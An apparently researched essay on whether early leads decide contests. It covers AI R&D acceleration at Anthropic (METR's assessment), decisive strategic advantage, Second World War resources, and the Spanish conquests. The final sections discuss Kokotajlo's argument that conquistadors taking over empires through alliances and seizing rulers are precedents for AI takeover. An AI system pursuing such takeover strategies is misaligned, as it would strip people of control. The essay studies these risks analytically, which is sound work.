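AI is one of the technologies that help to develop their own successors, and this may affect whether leads grow or shrink. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

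METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

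The estimate is uncertain, since different ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the argument, including why it credits AI with most of the speed-up. The redactions are also a small piece of evidence about the race, since Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals could use.

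Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster the researchers themselves must be going. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better software. If the growth of training runs hasn't sped up, software must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the total.
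2. Better software needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of the work, so the researchers must get four to nine times as much done.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the speed-up has to keep growing, and by now it may need to be around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, close to her figure. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and the second step depends on a deliberately simple model.

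How a speed-up changes the gap between AI developers depends on whether and when their rivals speed up too. Suppose a leader and a follower progress at the same rate, with the follower three months behind. If both double their pace on the same day, the follower reaches later milestones only a month and a half after the leader. But the follower may not speed up until its own AI is as good as the leader's was when the leader sped up. It then stays three months behind, which now amounts to six months of progress at the old rate. If only the leader doubles its pace, then after a year its lead equals 15 months of progress at the follower's rate.

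METR's figures don't show which of these is happening. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. Other companies may have sped up less, but METR also offered two explanations unrelated to their pace. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

### From months to a decisive strategic advantage

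In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently. In past races for important military technologies, the runner-up was typically months or a few years behind. Bostrom therefore thought the answer depended mostly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before any other project starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition at the same time.

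Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that the leader might gain a decisive advantage even in a slower transition. If everyone progresses faster, a follower who stays the same number of months behind has a larger technological gap to close. At ten times the usual pace, a four-month lead equals 40 months of ordinary progress, slightly more than the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5.

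A short calculation shows when a fixed delay turns into a growing advantage. If two rivals start at levels A and B and both grow exponentially at the same rate g, their ratio after time t is

(A × e^(gt)) / (B × e^(gt)) = A/B,

which never changes. Now suppose that the growth rate itself rises in proportion to the level already reached, as it might if AI did the research. Starting from a level of 1, the leader's level after t months could be 12/(12 − t). The follower is on the same curve three months later, at 12/(15 − t). The leader's advantage is then (15 − t)/(12 − t).

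| Months from now | Leader's advantage, exponential growth | Leader's advantage, faster-than-exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 6 | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 11 | 1.25 times | 4 times |
| 11.9 | 1.25 times | 31 times |

In both columns, the follower stays exactly three months behind. The ratio can grow very large even if nobody slows down or makes a mistake.

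In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argued that if economic growth became faster than exponential, the leading country could end up with nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Davidson and Tom Houlden also estimated how far AI software might improve after AI takes over the research. They thought there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. If three years of progress fit into one, a four-month lead would be worth about a year of progress at the ordinary rate.

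### Could the leader use it in time?

The growth in the last column of that table can't continue for long. Suppose both rivals hit the same ceiling, at 30 times the leader's starting level. The leader reaches it after 11.6 months, when it is 8.5 times as capable as the follower. Three months later the follower reaches it too, and the advantage is gone. To win for good, the leader has to use its advantage during those three months, such as by disabling its rival's project or building an industrial lead that keeps growing after the software has stopped improving. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and that was not enough time to secure a permanent lead.

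A shortage of computing power could also keep the growth from taking off. If software progress depends equally on work and on experiments, as Cotra assumes, doubling the pace of research takes four times the work when computing power stays the same. If experiments matter more than that, even a vast number of AI researchers would mostly wait for results. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check it.

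So far the evidence shows a single increase in speed, which is different from growth that keeps getting faster. A company that doubles its steady growth rate is still growing exponentially, and if its rivals do the same a few months later, the ratio between them settles at a new value. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The next few measurements should help show which kind of growth this is.

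Spillovers are harder to model, and they may matter most. A follower that steals the leader's model closes the whole gap at once, however large. A leader with a lot at stake might respond by publishing less, watching its staff more closely and keeping its best models to itself. Imitation and distillation would then largely stop working. The stable lag of the past two years is therefore a weak guide to a period when the leader stops selling access to its best system.

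Secrecy could also hide the leader's progress from rivals who might otherwise give up. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a follower quits when it can see that it is beaten. A government that believes it is losing a race for military supremacy cannot simply leave the market, so it may steal, sabotage or threaten instead. None of the patent-race models includes those moves.

If AI developers keep trading places every few months, knowing who is ahead today does little to help forecasters predict who will win. It helps far more once AI does most of the research and isn't held back by a lack of computing power. A developer that happened to be three months ahead at that point, perhaps because a training run went well, could briefly have a large advantage.

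## Was the Allied victory in the Second World War settled by resources?

Early successes can do more to decide the winner in a war than in a market, because each side can capture or destroy what the other has built. The Second World War is a good test of whether a large material advantage can prevail anyway, because the Allies eventually had one but lost most of the important campaigns until the middle of 1942.

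### Counting output and weapons

The economic historian Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compared the GDP of the great powers on each side. His ratios use the coalitions of 1942, so they count the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies even in the years before they joined. The last column below gives the ratio for the countries already fighting each other, calculated from his GDP figures.

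| Year | Allied output ÷ Axis output, coalitions of 1942 | Countries already at war |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 1940, after France fell | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

(The last column leaves out Japan until 1942, and both columns leave out the colonial empires. Britain's dominions and colonies together produced more than Britain did before the war, but most of their people were poor and could spare little for fighting.)

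So the Allies' large advantage dates from December 1941, when the United States entered the war. Their lead in weapons soon became even larger than their lead in output. These are Harrison's totals for 1942 to 1944:

| | Allies | Axis | Ratio | Ratio on the eastern front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles and carbines | 22.7 million | 8.5 million | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Guns | 1,208,000 | 395,000 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
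| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 184,000 | 40,000 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Combat aircraft | 300,000 | 115,000 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Major naval vessels | 7,461 | 1,359 | 5.5 | |

Harrison divides the war into two phases. Until some time in 1942, surprise and better fighting organisations let Germany and Japan defeat richer opponents. Once they had failed to win quickly, the war became one of attrition, and the side that could replace its losses won.

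In *Chartbook Newsletter 25*, the historian Adam Tooze thinks the real puzzle is why the Allies took so long to win. In his account, Germany was a partly backward country, with more people working on farms in the 1940s than serving in its armed forces. *Did Economics Cause World War II?* (Gordon, 2008) collects some of the comparisons from Tooze's book on the Nazi economy. The first American appropriation for Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied the Allies without immediate payment, was worth two years of German arms production. By the end of 1941, Britain had received 5,000 aircraft from the United States, while Germany had obtained 78 from France and the Netherlands.

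John Ellis went further in his book *Brute Force*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he considered the Allied victory inevitable and blamed clumsy generals for prolonging the war.

Phillips O'Brien, writing in *The Economics of the Second World War*, edited by Broadberry and Harrison, focuses on the air and sea war rather than the land battles. Aircraft made up about half or more of Germany's munitions output, while tanks usually made up closer to 5% than 10%. Germany's armour losses at Kursk, one of the largest tank battles of the war, came to about 0.2% of a year's output. The Allies did far more damage by cutting off raw materials, bombing factories, and forcing Germany and Japan to send out badly trained pilots in faulty aircraft. At times Japan lost up to twice as many aircraft outside combat as in it.

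If O'Brien is right, Germany could not have lost much of its equipment in any single land battle. But armies also lose soldiers in battle, and most of the German soldiers who died in the war died fighting the Soviet Union. The Allies also had to win control of the air and sea before they could use it.

### Turning output into fighting power

The historian Richard Overy is the best-known critic of the idea that resources settled the war. In *World War Two* (2011), he argues that the result was still uncertain after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined Britain in 1941. British forces were close to defeat everywhere in 1942, and the United States still had a peacetime economy. The Soviet Union had lost two thirds of its heavy industry, and in six months the Germans had killed or captured more than five million of its soldiers.

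Overy argues that the Allies won because they learned. The Soviet Union moved more than 2,500 major factories out of the Germans' path and reorganised its tank and air forces on the German model. In the autumn of 1942, Stalin sharply reduced the Communist Party's control over his officers. American supplies, including 363,000 trucks, also helped.

Harrison's figures support Overy on this point. In 1942, Soviet GDP was only about two thirds of Germany's, and both countries spent a little over 60% of their national income on the war. Yet the Soviet Union built nearly four times as many tanks and almost twice as many combat aircraft. In *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, Harrison sees nothing in the two countries' prewar resources that would have predicted this lead, and by elimination he attributes it to mass production.

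The Soviet Union's survival is even harder to predict from resources alone. Harrison observes that poor countries' economies tended to disintegrate under massive attack, as Russia's had in the First World War and China's did after 1937. Anyone who applied that rule in June 1941 would have predicted a Soviet collapse.

Still, Overy and the economic historians disagree less than they seem to. The Wilson Quarterly's review *Victory Under Scrutiny* points out that Overy sometimes comes close to saying that material strength decided the result. Two of his central questions are how the Soviet Union and the United States managed to produce so much. He doubts that anyone could have taken this output for granted, while Harrison thinks it could be expected of a rich country. They disagree most about the Soviet Union, which was not rich.

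They also use evidence at different scales. Overy stresses how narrowly the Allies won particular battles, writing that they won Midway by "ten bombs in ten minutes" (quoted in War Room's *With such overwhelming numbers, how could the Allies not win?*). But a war of many close battles need not be close, just as a small bias in each step can make the overall direction of a long random walk nearly certain. A different result in a close battle could have changed who won the war only if its effects had lasted.

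### How long would a defeat at Midway have mattered?

On 4 June 1942, American dive-bombers fatally damaged four of Japan's six large aircraft carriers near Midway, an atoll in the central Pacific. The Americans lost one of the three carriers they had there. Suppose the result had been reversed as completely as possible, so that the Americans lost all three and Japan lost none. Suppose also that neither navy lost another carrier and that both built the same ships as they really did. They would then have had these numbers of large carriers:

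| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| After the battle | 3 | 6 |
| End of 1942 | 4 | 6 |
| End of 1943 | 10 | 6 |
| End of 1944 | 17 | 11 |
| August 1945 | 20 | 11 |

The United States would have passed Japan in May 1943. New carriers needed several months of training before they could fight, so the advantage at sea would have arrived around the end of that year. The table also leaves out smaller carriers, of which the United States completed nine in 1943 alone. (Counting two converted liners that Japan completed in 1942 would move the crossing point to November 1943.)

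Japan could not have prevented this by winning at Midway, because the US Navy had ordered eleven of the new carriers in 1940. Even if the Americans had lost the battle, they would have ended 1943 with as many large carriers as they actually had, because in reality they lost two of their surviving carriers around Guadalcanal later in 1942.

But Japan would have had six large carriers at the end of 1943 instead of two. The Americans could hardly have landed on Guadalcanal in August 1942, and their advance across the Pacific might have started a year late. They might also have diverted ships and troops from Europe to the Pacific, which could have delayed the invasion of France.

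None of this would have given Japan a good chance of winning by force. By Harrison's figures, the American economy was more than six times the size of Japan's in 1942. Japan's leaders hoped that the United States would tire of the war and negotiate, and a disastrous American defeat at Midway would have made that somewhat more likely. But the American public was still angry about Pearl Harbor and probably would not have accepted a Japanese empire in the Pacific because of one lost battle.

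### Decisions that determined who was fighting

Three other turning points could have changed the coalition itself. The ratios below use each country's real GDP in 1942, although those figures would also have been different if history had gone another way.

| Change | Who would have been fighting | Allied output ÷ Axis output |
|---|---|---|
| None | All the great powers | 2.1 |
| Britain makes peace in 1940 | Soviet Union against the European Axis | 0.4 |
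| The Soviet Union collapses in 1941 | United States and Britain against the whole Axis | 1.8 |
| Germany does not declare war on the United States | Britain and the Soviet Union against the European Axis | 0.9 |

In May 1940, as France was collapsing, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to find out through Italy what peace terms Germany might offer. Winston Churchill opposed this and prevailed after three days of argument in the cabinet. He had been prime minister for less than three weeks, and had got the job partly because Halifax didn't want it.

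Talks might well have failed, since Halifax insisted that Britain must stay independent. But if they had succeeded, the peace could have lasted for years. Germany would have escaped the British blockade and bombing, and the United States would have had no base near Europe from which to attack. Of the moments historians usually name, this is the one where a few people's choices were most likely to change who dominated Europe.

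Some historians think Germany would have taken Moscow in late 1941 if Hitler hadn't sent tanks south to Kiev in August. According to Gordon, Tooze blames supply problems instead. The German supply system could not properly support an army more than 500 km inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow was about twice that far. Fuel trucks burned as much fuel on a 500 km journey as they delivered.

If Moscow had fallen, the Soviet Union might still have fought on. Much of its government had already moved to Kuibyshev, and many of its arms factories had moved east. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States and Britain would still have outproduced the Axis by 1.8 to 1, or by 1.6 to 1 if the Axis had obtained a third of Soviet output. But they would have faced most of the German army when they landed in France, and might have needed several more years, or atomic bombs, to win.

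Germany declared war on the United States on 11 December 1941, although its treaty with Japan did not oblige it to join a war that Japan had started. After Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt had asked Congress to declare war only on Japan. If Hitler had waited, Americans might have demanded that their forces deal with Japan first.

The delay would probably have been months rather than years. American warships were already escorting convoys in the Atlantic, and a German submarine had sunk one of them in October. The ratio of 0.9 also leaves out American supplies, which were reaching Britain before the United States entered the war.

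These examples all concern ways the Axis might have done better, but its greatest success was partly luck. Tooze describes Germany's 1940 attack through Belgium to the Channel as a high-risk improvisation that happened to work. If it had failed, Germany would probably have lost sooner. Chance therefore mattered a great deal in the victory over France, but reversing that victory would not have changed the eventual winner.

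Conquest can create increasing returns, because captured land and factories help to pay for the next campaign. Measured by prewar output, the territory that the Axis controlled roughly doubled between 1938 and 1942, from $751 billion to $1,552 billion. But Harrison's total for the Allies also doubled, from $1,024 billion to $2,069 billion, because Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States. (The second Allied figure includes China, which was already fighting Japan. Without it, the two sides were nearly level.)

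The Axis also gained less from its conquests than these totals suggest. In Broadberry and Harrison's collection, Hein Klemann estimates that the occupied countries' combined economies were twice the size of Germany's but paid for less than 30% of its war spending. Conquest did little to fund further conquest, and it made enemies of countries with far more to spend.

### What people expected at the time

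Some apparently rational people expected the Allies to win, contrary to Overy's judgement, quoted by Harrison, that "no rational man in early 1942 would have guessed at the eventual outcome." David Edgerton, also in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, reports that British economists were confident of victory in 1939 and that some remained so after France fell. Geoffrey Crowther, the editor of *The Economist*, put the national income of Britain and its dominions at 40 units, against 55 for the whole of Nazi Europe. He found this encouraging because richer populations could devote more of their income to weapons.

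Britain's military chiefs were less sure, and advised in May 1940 that Britain could continue the war with some chance of success only if the United States gave it full economic and financial support. In the same year, the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto told his prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year against Britain and the United States, but had no confidence in what would follow. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and lost the Battle of Midway six months later.

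Forecasts about the Soviet Union were much worse. The day after Germany invaded, the American secretary of war passed on his staff's estimate that Germany would need one to three months to win. Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, wrote in early July 1941 that the campaign was practically won. Tooze recounts that by August Halder was writing that Germany had underestimated its opponent.

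These examples are a poor sample, because people tend to remember forecasts that turned out strikingly right or wrong. But they suggest that contemporaries could judge the value of American industry better than the resilience of the Soviet state.

Knowing the result makes it hard to judge how likely it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Readers who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while readers told the British had won put it at 57%. In a follow-up experiment, asking people to answer as if they didn't know the result didn't remove the bias. Historians of the Second World War also know who won, so forecasts from the time are a useful check on their sense of what was inevitable.

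### Rules for changing the past

Counterfactual history becomes guesswork if a writer can change anything. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Virtual History*, would allow only alternatives that people at the time can be shown to have considered. The British cabinet's debate meets this test because its minutes record the arguments. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who edited a 1996 book on counterfactuals in world politics, also asked writers to change as little of the known history as possible and to state each link between the change and its consequences.

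The change must also be compatible with the facts the writer leaves unchanged. Gordon suggests that a few more tank divisions would have let Germany push through Egypt and reach the oil of the Middle East by mid-1942. But he also notes that the German army in North Africa was badly short of supplies. More tanks would have needed more fuel, which had to cross the Mediterranean and then travel long distances by road. The writer would therefore also have to give Germany more ships, ports and trucks.

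A fair counterfactual also includes the other side's response. Japan's opponents would have changed their plans after losing three carriers. Because each later step adds uncertainty, a prediction about the year after the change is more reliable than one about the following decade. The table of carriers is fairly reliable for 1943, since shipyards were already building most of the American ships, but much less reliable for 1945.

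Finally, anyone trying to measure contingency should look for accidents that helped the losers as well as those that hurt them. The many books about how Hitler could have won focus on Germany's missed chances, which are a biased sample of the ways the war could have gone.

### Winner, date, cost and terms

Harrison, Tooze and Ellis all treat Allied victory as likely once the coalition of 1942 was in place. The case is strong, especially for the Pacific. In Europe, victory depended more on the Soviet Union surviving another year, which one would not have predicted from prewar output alone. A forecaster in June 1940 had much less evidence to work with, because neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had joined the war.

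Resources were a poor guide to when the war would end. The ratio of Allied to Axis output rose only from 2.0 in 1941 to 2.3 in 1943, while the Axis went from winning to losing. Harrison attributes how long Germany and Japan held out to the quality of their forces.

The loss of life was even harder to foresee, and it differed greatly among the winners. Harrison estimates that the war killed 18 to 19% of the Soviet working population, compared with about 1% in Britain and the United States.

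The terms of the peace depended heavily on timing. The positions of the Soviet and Western armies in 1945 largely determined which European countries became communist. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the United States tested its first atomic bomb. If an earlier setback had prolonged the war in Europe by six months, the Allies would probably still have won, but they might have dropped the first bomb on Berlin.

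## How small Spanish forces toppled the Aztec and Inca empires

Counting people and resources would have given a fairly good forecast in 1942, but a terrible one in 1519. In April of that year Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men. By August 1521 he held the capital of an empire that *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) estimates had about six million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro led 168 men into the Inca Empire, which had perhaps 10 million people, and a year later he was in its capital. The historian Inga Clendinnen called the victory in Mexico "awesomely implausible" (quoted in University of Warwick lecture notes). A forecaster needs to know whether the Spaniards had an advantage that a head count misses or were just very lucky.

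### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Cortés had left Cuba against its governor's orders. He marched inland with about 300 Spaniards, according to HistoryNet. On the way to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, he entered Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four small kingdoms that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. The Tlaxcalans attacked him, and Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, concludes that they were winning. They had killed almost a fifth of the Spaniards and wounded nearly all the rest. Cortés was down to about 250 men and ten injured horses, and he was running out of food and ammunition. Then the Tlaxcalan rulers made peace and became his most important allies.

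In November 1519 Cortés entered Tenochtitlan and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The following spring, the governor of Cuba sent about 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. He attacked their camp at night with fewer than 300 Spaniards, captured Narváez and recruited most of the survivors. But the people of Tenochtitlan had risen against the garrison he had left there. Moctezuma died in the fighting, and on the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fled the island city along a causeway. By the time they reached Tlaxcala, they had lost more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans.

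Narváez's expedition had also brought smallpox. It reached Tenochtitlan by the autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. Cortés returned with 13 small warships, built from timber that Tlaxcalans had cut, to control the lake around the city. The siege lasted from late May to 13 August 1521. He had about 1,000 Spaniards and an estimated 50,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies, so at most one besieger in 50 was Spanish.

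### Peru, 1532 to 1572

An epidemic, probably of smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s. Two of his other sons then fought a civil war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had just won it when Pizarro arrived. On 16 November 1532 Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards in the main square of Cajamarca with several thousand mostly unarmed attendants, leaving his army outside the town. Pizarro's men charged out of the surrounding buildings, killed many of the attendants and seized the emperor, without losing any of their own men.

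Pizarro collected an enormous ransom for Atahualpa but executed him in July 1533, and reached Cusco, the capital, in November. He ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped in 1536 and besieged Cusco and Lima. He took neither city, but he and his successors held out in the forested mountains until 1572. Wiener, in *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*, counts 36 years of guerrilla war.

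### Swords, horses and ships

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond used Cajamarca to explain how Europeans conquered so much of the world. The immediate causes he lists include steel weapons, guns, horses, ships, infectious disease, writing and centralised government. Guns were probably the least useful of the weapons. Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) reprints a passage in which the historian Matthew Restall explains why. The Spaniards had few cannons and no roads to move them on, and damp ruined the powder. A man with a firearm was lucky to fire one shot before using it as a club.

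Steel swords were longer and less brittle than Aztec obsidian blades, and a Spaniard in armour could fight for hours with only light wounds. The military historian John Guilmartin thought that the Spaniards' other advantages mattered only because they fought so effectively at close quarters. He also stressed horses, since Andean infantry had never faced a cavalry charge.

An advantage that depends on surprise lasts only until the other side has seen it a few times, and the defenders learned to counter the Spanish cavalry. Mikecz (2026), in *Re-Visualizing History*, describes how Manco's soldiers at Cusco barricaded and flooded the streets, dug holes and destroyed bridges so that the Spaniards had to dismount.

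Ships gave the Spaniards a more lasting advantage. If they lost an expedition, they could send another, but no Aztec or Inca army could cross the Atlantic to attack Spain.

### Allies with aims of their own

Restall points out in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that Indigenous fighters vastly outnumbered their Spanish allies and saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were secondary. He attributes most of the outcome to disease, native disunity and steel, and thinks Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing.

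In Hassig's account, Tlaxcala made peace with Cortés largely because of its own politics. Two of its four kingdoms competed for control. Xicotencatl the Younger, heir to one of them, commanded the army and wanted to keep fighting. Maxixcatl, king of the other, would have lost influence if Xicotencatl had won, and he backed peace. The council told Xicotencatl four times to stop. He gave in only when Maxixcatl's troops and those of an allied city went home.

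Hassig infers these motives mostly from who stood to gain. The American Historical Association describes a different split, between Xicotencatl and his own father. But the Tlaxcalans also had a good military reason to change sides. Mesoamerican armies tried to break through each other's lines but rarely succeeded, because they all had the same weapons. A few Spaniards with horses and guns could open a gap, and Tlaxcala had enough warriors to exploit it. An alliance therefore made sense for both sides, though it could easily have come a week too late for Cortés.

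#### How alliances snowballed

Cortés's alliances had increasing returns. Each victory made him look more likely to win, which brought him more allies and made the next victory easier. Similarly, American brands joined the VHS group in 1977 because they expected it to dominate. Kokotajlo generalizes in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that a conqueror can start small because he doesn't have to defeat all his rivals at once.

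An army of 500 that triples in size after every success has more than 120,000 men after five successes. If it grows by only 10% each time, it has about 800. Someone who commented on Kokotajlo's talk compared this to an epidemic. Once an invader gains more from each success than he loses, the size of his conquest depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer, and much less on the size of his advantage. The Incas outnumbered Pizarro's men by about 60,000 to one, but his victory doesn't show that his advantage per man was that large.

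Defeats could drive allies away. When the Tlaxcalans had Cortés pinned down in 1519, he could not retreat, because his allies from the coast might have turned on him. On 30 June 1521, five weeks into the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards in one battle, and many of the allies left. Hassig says such departures were normal in Mesoamerican warfare, where support rose and fell with the fighting and nobody treated leaving as treason. Most of the allies came back when the Spaniards were still there a few weeks later.

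The best evidence that allies mattered comes from Peru, where Spaniards travelled some of the same roads twice. Between August and November 1533, Pizarro marched from Cajamarca to Cusco with 300 to 500 Spaniards and lost five or six of them. Spanish eyewitnesses hardly mention anyone else on their side. But the expedition carried at least 17,000 kg of gold and silver, which alone would have needed about 1,000 porters. From evidence like this, Mikecz estimates that more than 10,000 Andeans, Central Americans and Africans accompanied the Spaniards. Local communities supplied food, and Inca allies scouted up to 700 km ahead.

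In 1536 Pizarro sent five expeditions from Lima to relieve Cusco. Manco's armies wiped out four and chased the fifth back to the coast. The Spaniards had the same swords and horses as before and faced equally steep mountains, but many of their former allies had changed sides, so they no longer knew what lay ahead. The comparison with Pizarro's original march is imperfect, because these expeditions were much smaller and Manco's generals had learned how to fight cavalry. Still, the Spaniards in Cusco and Lima survived largely because thousands of other Andeans stayed with them.

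#### Seizing the ruler

Taking a ruler hostage let the Spaniards use his government before they were strong enough to defeat it. People still obeyed Atahualpa's orders while he was a prisoner, and his generals held back for fear of getting him killed. This worked best where one man gave the orders and was hard to replace. Atahualpa had just defeated his main rival and then had him killed, so the empire had no obvious alternative ruler. The Aztecs were less dependent on one man. They tolerated Moctezuma's captivity for about seven months, then chose a new emperor and drove the Spaniards out.

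### Was a modest advantage enough?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that a small force with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents can sometimes conquer a large region. He offered this as a precedent for a takeover by AI. In his view, the conquistadors knew little about the places they invaded and spent much of their time fighting each other, yet still won.

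Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Afonso usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons, and no epidemic or civil war helped him. Kokotajlo had not heard of Afonso when he started writing, but predicted from the first two cases that there would be a third and found one when he looked. That is better than picking examples to fit a finished theory, but someone who searches for successful conquerors won't come across many failures.

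Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He suggests that the Spaniards and Portuguese also had more experience of conquest. Portugal had been taking ports and building forts along the African coast for decades, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done to Moctezuma, while Atahualpa had no comparable example to learn from.

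#### The argument about disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, replied that disease was the main cause and that Kokotajlo had barely mentioned it. He pointed to Africa, where people had more resistance to European diseases and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed mostly about what an epidemic does to a state. Kokotajlo argued that even if disease had killed 90% of the Incas, the rest would still have outnumbered Pizarro's men by about 6,000 to one, so something else must explain his victory. Barnett thought that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command breaks down. Kokotajlo added a caveat to his essay limiting the claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading several histories of the conquests.

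The dates partly support him. Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and captured Moctezuma before smallpox reached Mexico, and the first epidemic there killed far less than 90% of the population. It also killed leaders allied with Cortés. One of them, Maxixcatl, died in December 1520 and left his throne to a boy of twelve or thirteen, which put the alliance at risk. Hassig suspects that this is why Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged a few months later, officially for desertion.

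Cortés had not yet won when smallpox arrived. The Aztecs had just driven him out, and the disease left them to face his siege with a new emperor and a weakened population. In Peru, disease did much of its damage by starting the civil war. Kokotajlo was probably wrong to drop the caveat, because neither conquest shows what would have happened to a healthy, united empire.

#### Was the advantage really modest?

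Another reader replied to Kokotajlo by quoting the military historian Bret Devereaux, who thinks the Spaniards' military advantage was enormous. In his view, Native American armies were thousands of years behind in the equipment that mattered, and any one of steel, horses or disciplined infantry would probably have been enough. Even a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have reached the Americas.

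Steel, horses and discipline may have been enough for a large army to win. It is harder to believe they were enough for a few hundred men, since Cortés had all three in Tlaxcala and was losing. They seem to have made the Spaniards very valuable allies, but not strong enough to win by themselves.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo wrote that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts to set against their successes. Restall says that failures outnumbered successes. These are some of the better-known ones:

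| Expedition | Spaniards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 | The Maya killed about half of them, and Córdoba died of his wounds |
| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | About 200 | The Calusa drove them off and fatally wounded him |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–35 | Several hundred | Two attempts failed, and his son took the north of the peninsula in the 1540s |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 went inland | Four survived |
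| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | About 600 | About half survived, and they conquered nothing |
| Gonzalo Pizarro, Amazonia, 1541–42 | About 200 | Hunger forced them back, and most died or left on the way |
| Valdivia, southern Chile, from 1550 | A few hundred | The Mapuche killed him in 1553 and destroyed the southern towns after 1598 |

Hernando de Soto's failure is the most informative. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, and he took to North America over 200 horses and more than three times as many men as Pizarro had there. He repeatedly used Pizarro's tactic of seizing local rulers. This got him food and porters, but no chief ruled more than a small part of the region, so there was no empire to take over. In 1540 Tascalusa, a chief he had seized, led him into an ambush at the fortified town of Mabila.

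The Mapuche had no single ruler to capture, and they learned quickly. Lautaro had worked as Pedro de Valdivia's groom and knew how the Spaniards used horses. He later led the attack that killed Valdivia. The Mapuche also became excellent riders. Spain eventually accepted a frontier at the Biobío River, and most of the land south of it stayed independent until Chile's army occupied it in the late nineteenth century.

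Kokotajlo and Restall are partly counting different things. Many expeditions never found a state worth conquering, and Kokotajlo later guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas and mostly starved. The Spaniards did much better against densely populated farming societies whose people already paid tribute to a ruler. Besides the Aztecs and Incas, the Tarascan kingdom in western Mexico and the Muisca of highland Colombia had fallen by about 1540. A conqueror could replace such a state's rulers and keep collecting the tribute.

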